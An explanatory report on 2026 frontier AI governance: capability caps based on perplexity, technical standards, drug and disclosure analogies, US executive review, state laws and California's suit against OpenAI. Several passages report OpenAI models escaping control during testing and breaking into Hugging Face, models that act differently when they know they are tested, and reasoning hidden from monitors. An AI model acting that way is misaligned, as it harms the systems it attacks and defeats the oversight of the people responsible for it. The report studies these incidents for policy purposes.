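On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure for such limits.

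Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appeared, then:

- loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*
- perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, meaning that on average the model was as uncertain as if choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and count it the same way.

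OpenAI proposes that developers measure perplexity after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki arguing that a shared metric could inform safety standards across the industry. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who was not sure that perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than the computing power used in training, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power.

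Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post.

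| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to reflect gains in capability at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

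He also objected that developers could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains. An outside evaluator with access to the training run might catch this, so a loss limit would probably need embedded evaluators to work.

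His remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan pointed out that Anthropic's larger models had lower scores on an automated measure of misalignment, with 2.67 for Fable 5.2 compared with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5. But he cautioned that the larger models are more aware of being tested, so their scores may understate their misalignment.

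An independent study by Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, concluded that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity gain capability 52% as fast as the best open models do overall, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 5. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applied to the leading closed models. Companies under a cap might also put much more effort into the methods it still allowed.

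Kaplan's objections are convincing against perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it as one of several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. Kaplan conceded that a stronger pre-trained model can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down for a monitor to read. A limit on pre-training would address that danger even if it missed others.

He suggested tracking a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with embedded auditors and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. Several measures are harder to game than one, but also harder to agree on. Companies would need a rule for a model that exceeds one limit but stays within the others.

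A common limit could ease the competitive problem, because each company would know what its rivals had promised and could check in published figures whether they had kept to it. It would not settle which safeguards are adequate at each stage, a question companies already disagree about for release.

### What technical standards cover

The most widely known general standards describe how an organisation should manage AI risk but don't limit how much risk it may take. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, NIST advises organisations to plan for monitoring after deployment, incident response, recovery and taking a system out of service. NIST wrote that the framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's system for managing AI. Companies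 can hire an auditor to certify that they meet them, as Anthropic did in January 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, works on more specific practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its reports describe how members test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and choose safeguards. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, one of the few shared arrangements for what happens after launch. The forum cannot stop a member from releasing a model, and its members' agreements do not bind outside companies such as DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

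It is easier to count standards documents than to measure how much companies use them. A certificate shows that a company has a process, and a safety framework may cite a standard, but neither shows that staff follow it. Gaps in the standards are easier to see, and include monitoring, jailbreak severity and embedded evaluations.

Anthropic has suggested that standards bodies and auditors could review developers' safety arguments and enforce quality through voluntary arrangements in the short run. In the long run, it thinks third parties should decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough. Under that system a reviewer could reject a safety argument, which no standard today allows. But a developer could leave a voluntary scheme after a rejection, and would be most tempted to leave when it had a valuable model waiting for release.

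### Drug approval and surveillance

In 1937 a US company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The law did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an elixir, a word reserved for products containing alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, a 1962 law required companies to provide evidence that a new drug works and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

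Drug companies therefore agreed after deaths and legislation, and a public agency enforced the agreement. A company that disagreed with the FDA about acceptable risk still could not sell the drug without its approval. Its competitors faced the same rule, so a careful company did not lose the market to one that skipped the tests.

Drug regulation continues after approval because trials are too small to find rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. If 10 million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could have that side effect. Manufacturers must therefore report harms after sale, and the FDA can require new studies and warnings. The FDA gained some of those powers only in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks and had been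 on sale for five years.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, examined this approach in *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023). It compared advanced AI models with the riskiest medical devices the FDA oversees, and recommended approval gates where developers must prove that their models are safe. It also wanted regulators to have direct access to the evidence and to keep monitoring models after launch. The institute's argument fits AI best on the burden of proof, because today an outsider usually has to show that a model is dangerous, often without seeing the tests.

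The comparison with drug approval is weaker on what those tests would measure. Karnofsky points out that approval generally relies on studies of a drug's effects on predefined indicators of health. A drug has a stated use and dose, while people use one AI model for homework, hacking and medical advice. A drug's chemical makeup also stays the same for decades, but Anthropic replaced its leading models within ten weeks. Most side effects harm the patient, who can weigh them against the benefit, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

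### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Software security developed a norm for disclosing flaws with much less law. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible, which gets a fixed time to repair it before the finder publishes the details. In 1988 the Morris worm spread through a large share of the computers then on the internet. The US defence research agency responded by funding a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate reports of flaws. The centre later adopted a default deadline of 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, has used 90 days since 2014.

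Researchers forced much of the change. Companies had often ignored private reports of flaws or threatened the people who made them, so some researchers published flaws without warning. This put customers at risk and embarrassed the companies. A deadline suited both sides better. The researcher enforces it, because the company knows that the researcher will publish when the deadline passes, even if the repair is not ready.

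An AI evaluator under contract usually can't decide for itself when to publish. METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions from their pilot, and an assessor that has agreed to requests for delay cannot set its own deadline. METR's terms at Anthropic are closer to coordinated disclosure, since METR can publish without permission. People outside the companies can publish a jailbreak of a public model whenever they like, but they have no access to internal models.

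Jailbreaks also differ from ordinary software flaws. A patch can usually remove a particular coding mistake, and the finder can test the patch. Anthropic's repair to Fable blocked one technique but interrupted harmless work more often, and a related technique might still work. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the finder has to tell every company affected. Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier because the information people get through it remains useful after the developer blocks it. A banking flaw loses most of its value to criminals once banks install the patch, but someone who has already obtained instructions for a pathogen can still use them.

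Coordinated disclosure therefore suits cybersecurity jailbreaks and monitoring faults better than findings about biological weapons. For the most dangerous findings, an evaluator could tell other developers and a government at once and publish only that it had found a serious problem.

### Revising imperfect rules or fixing them early

US drug law took 69 years to get from the 1938 act to the surveillance powers of 2007. Karnofsky doubts that there is that much time for AI. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, but the risks from AI are broader and vaguer. Good evidence about them may not be available until dangerous systems exist. Researchers have no past AI-assisted attacks of the kind people fear, no usable statistics and no proven safety programme to copy.

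Some people conclude from this that AI development should wait until risk management matures, and others conclude that regulation should wait until then. Karnofsky disagrees with both groups. He favours the rough, frequently revised rules he compared to early software, and wants governments to leave room for them.

The argument over perplexity supports him. A law that set a loss limit early would have stopped a weaker model and allowed a stronger one, and legislators might have taken years to correct it. The terms evaluators work under have also improved through practice. In the summer pilot, METR could not disclose redactions, but by October it could dispute them in public, at least at Anthropic.

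When a company revises its own rules, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is correcting a mistake or escaping a burdensome promise. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Some changes made the rules clearer, but the February 2026 rewrite dropped the implied promise to pause. Competition pushes companies towards less burdensome rules, so repeated revisions can weaken them even if nobody has concluded that the risk is lower. Learning from mistakes also works only if the mistakes are survivable. The 1937 sulfanilamide poisonings killed more than 100 people and led to a better drug law, but an engineered pandemic would be an unacceptable way to learn that a threshold was too high.

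Karnofsky's case is therefore much stronger for thresholds and tests, where the science changes with each generation of models, than for rules about openness, which don't depend on that science. Developers could already agree that evaluators may always disclose redactions, that staff may speak to evaluators without fear of dismissal, and that a company must explain any weakening of its safety policy before the change takes effect. Companies could then keep revising their thresholds, and outsiders would have a better chance of noticing when a revision mainly served the company.

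## Government review and legal duties

Unlike voluntary schemes, laws bind developers whether or not they agree to them. Governments can ask to see a model before launch, require developers to publish and report certain information, and sue them when something goes wrong. American authorities did all three in 2026. Most of the resulting duties are about disclosure and let developers decide how much risk to accept. When the US government held back a model, it published no standard for doing so.

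### The June 2026 order

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

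The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Some accounts, such as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), describe the 30 days as running up to public release, but the public could wait much longer. If the government took 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 30 before its public release, the public would get it two months after the government did.

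The review covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would fall outside it.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This addressed some people's fear that the voluntary review proposed in the draft could lead to licensing. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Their loudest objection was that review would slow American developers in the race with China. The version Trump signed 12 days later cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Frazier, also writing in Lawfare, considered the order's section on vetting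 models "conspicuously hands-off" because developers could choose whether to take part.

### Export controls and the delay to GPT-5.6

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to suspend both models for everyone. Export controls rest on a different legal power from the June order, so the order's disclaimer did not apply to them.

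The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the controls were poorly suited to this case. They normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, but this order cut off a whole service for every foreign national. The department often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but it negotiated the terms for lifting this one in private, which gave the next developer no guidance. An unnamed White House official defended the controls, telling Politico they were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

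OpenAI was the next developer affected. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post that day. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, but it saw cooperating as the best way to reach a wider launch.

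Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, and OpenAI released it to the public that month. The government had in effect added a stage of at least 12 days to the release, whereas OpenAI had chosen the stages itself for GPT-2 in 2019.

### The argument that this is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August 2026), technology policy specialist Adam Conner made the fullest case that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. Its action against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer, and OpenAI gave in two weeks later. Conner therefore considers the framework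 voluntary "in name only".

He works for a progressive think tank, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as the start of an involuntary preapproval system, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

Just Security, another legal site, countered that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute authorizing it, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt. A true licensing law makes it illegal to release a model without permission. No such law applied to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to the delay. A government may also need a way to act against a dangerous product already on the market, and doing so once does not make every product subject to approval. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have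 been legitimate.

This reply is right about the law but less convincing about practice. Courts can stop an unlawful demand only if somebody sues, and a company that agrees to a request has little to challenge. A lawsuit is also little help to a developer that replaces its leading model every ten weeks. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, though two cases in one month are not enough to show that every later release needed approval. An ordinary licensing body would be easier for developers to deal with, because it would normally publish its criteria, give reasons and allow appeals.

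The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. The framework was still secret when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, a follow-up for Lawfare, which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a hacking test could help attackers or let developers train for it. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers would know whether the review applies to them.

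### Duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU, California and New York have published their rules. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, but companies that do not sign it must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

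California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no developer has had to comply with it.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Broadly the same large developers as in California |
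| What comes out before or at release | A risk report for the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed to manage the risk | A public transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and publish a safety framework | A framework and report similar to California's |
| Incidents to report | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Broadly similar to California's |
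| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California. For a developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion, the EU's maximum is €600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. However, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. That June, before it had those powers, it had to reach an agreement with Anthropic to get access to Mythos, PPC Land reported.

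SB 53 legally requires some things that developers already did by habit. A developer can put the required information in a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A delay like Google's in 2025, when it took three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now bring a fine if the model was over the computing threshold and its "experimental" launch counted as deployment.

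The law also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting such risks. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law, so rival developers and outside researchers don't learn from them.

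### The break-in that nobody had to report

OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, about six months after California's SB 53 took effect, but the law did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency services office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

The reason is in the California law's definitions, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) sets out. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Deception counts without an injury, but only if it increases catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's list seems to fit this case better because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody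 is injured, and these must be reported within five days.

A shorter deadline helps only after the developer knows what has happened. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so one that monitors its models poorly may discover an incident late, or never, without missing the deadline.

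Mackenzie Arnold of the research institute LawAI concluded from this and other escapes that voluntary reports were not enough. Arnold called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate serious incidents, and for more visibility into how developers use models internally. Without the power to investigate, a regulator has to rely entirely on reports and cannot find out what a company has missed.

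### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework required models with a high cybersecurity risk to have extra protection against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The model had reached that risk level, but the group said OpenAI did not appear to have added the protection before release.

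OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this was a misreading. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk coincided with an ability to work autonomously over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model.

The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company that makes precise promises is easier to catch breaking them than one that makes vague promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. Companies may also change their plans. Still, a company that makes a false statement about its safety framework can now be fined in California, where previously it risked mainly bad publicity. The Attorney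 General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

### Process and release bar

SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and describe them honestly, so two companies that accept very different levels of risk can both comply. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only made developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

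Legislators in both states had tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass deaths. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban, which the later amendments removed. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than the wording in companies' own frameworks, but a court would have decided what it meant. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, also gave up compulsory outside audits to get SB 53 passed. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he said such audits might return under the state's next governor.

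The EU comes closer to setting a limit on acceptable risk. Under the Code, a developer must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable and go ahead only if the model stays within it. The developer still chooses the level, and the EU has not published a figure of its own. But the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model and, if necessary, require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the Commission used that power against a developer that had met its own criteria, it would be judging the criteria as well as the model, and other developers would learn roughly how much risk the Commission would accept.

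### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that this was the first suit by any state over these cyberattacks.

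No court has yet ruled on any of California's allegations against OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety, obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly, KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported. That figure depends on what OpenAI treats as losing control and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

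OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Other companies' models have also broken into outside systems, which supports OpenAI's complaint but makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

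California's suit against OpenAI relies on two general laws, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation by each entity for every person OpenAI had misled, and it had misled a million people, the total would be $5 billion.

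The other claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. To rule on that, a court would have to weigh risk against benefit, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the misconduct. An order that specified how to isolate and monitor a model would bind only OpenAI, but other developers' lawyers would read it closely. The order would probably set a standard for testing rather than release, because the alleged failures happened before launch.

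Other suits concern released products. At least eight states have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous advice, and people have filed more than 30 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If such plaintiffs win, developers will have to count possible damages as a cost of releasing a model.

Liability works much better for frequent, limited harms than for catastrophes, such as the attacks that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. If a company worth $1 trillion helps cause $10 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little financial incentive to prevent the disaster. Lawsuits also take years, and the court has to trace the harm to a particular model.

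### For and against compulsory rules

Unlike a promise, a law can penalise any developer that releases a model too early to get ahead of competitors. To remove that advantage, the penalty has to be for releasing an unsafe model. SB 53 penalises developers for failing to publish, report or tell the truth, so a company that openly accepts a high risk keeps the same advantage over its careful rivals.

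The most serious objection to giving a government power over releases is that it could use that power for political favouritism. Conner gives two hypothetical examples: an administration could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or it could approve a release by a company in which the president's family has invested while blocking its competitor's. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, so people had reason to wonder whether the export controls were only about security. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what its models may output.

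These arguments are stronger against letting officials decide in secret than against passing a law. The government blocked Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6 without a statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact, but agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Published criteria and a right to appeal would not remove political pressure, but they would make unequal decisions easier to spot and reverse.

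Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but this exempts smaller companies from those duties even if their models are dangerous. The federal review may also favour established companies, which are better placed to become trusted partners and negotiate with officials.

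RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. If the American lead is three months, the low end of DeepSeek's estimate, a 12-day delay uses up about 13% of it, a 30-day delay uses a third, and the 90 days in the draft order would have used all of it. But these figures describe a lead in products on sale. The developer can keep improving its models while officials examine one of them, so a delay hurts its sales more than its technical progress. An unpredictable shutdown may do more commercial harm than a fixed 30-day review, because foreign customers cannot plan for it.

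### Proposals for a federal law

The two leading developers disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would override state laws and be based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315. It also wanted a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. CAISI would evaluate models but could not block them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

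Eight days later, Anthropic published its own framework alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for aviation-style rules. Officials would need a rule for what counts as failing in order to block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, so Amodei's plan would have the government, rather than companies, choose the standard for release. OpenAI's plan would make a common process compulsory but leave that choice with companies.

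OpenAI's plan would be easier to pass and harder to abuse than Amodei's. It would also give every American developer the same reporting duties, which is better than having several overlapping state laws. But it would stop states from adopting anything stricter, such as the ban on unreasonable risk that New York dropped. Amodei's plan deals more directly with a developer willing to accept too much risk, but it depends heavily on competent and independent officials.

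Conner's proposals would limit the potential for abuse by letting the executive branch restrict a model only temporarily, and only with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The Atlantic Council also favours legislation, because the next administration can easily undo an executive measure.

Several bills were before Congress in 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it received a report of a serious incident. In August the Senate Commerce Committee planned to take up frontier AI legislation within weeks, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an assessment by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

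Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. They will then be able to hold the hearings Conner wants and demand to see the secret framework without the president's agreement. A new law will need his signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Compulsory incident reports and audits seem easier to agree on than a power to block releases, since OpenAI has already accepted state reporting rules as the basis for a federal law and the leading companies accepted outside auditors at the White House in September. State laws may be the hardest issue to negotiate. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, and OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws. Wiener has called it outrageous to restrain the states when Congress has passed nothing itself.
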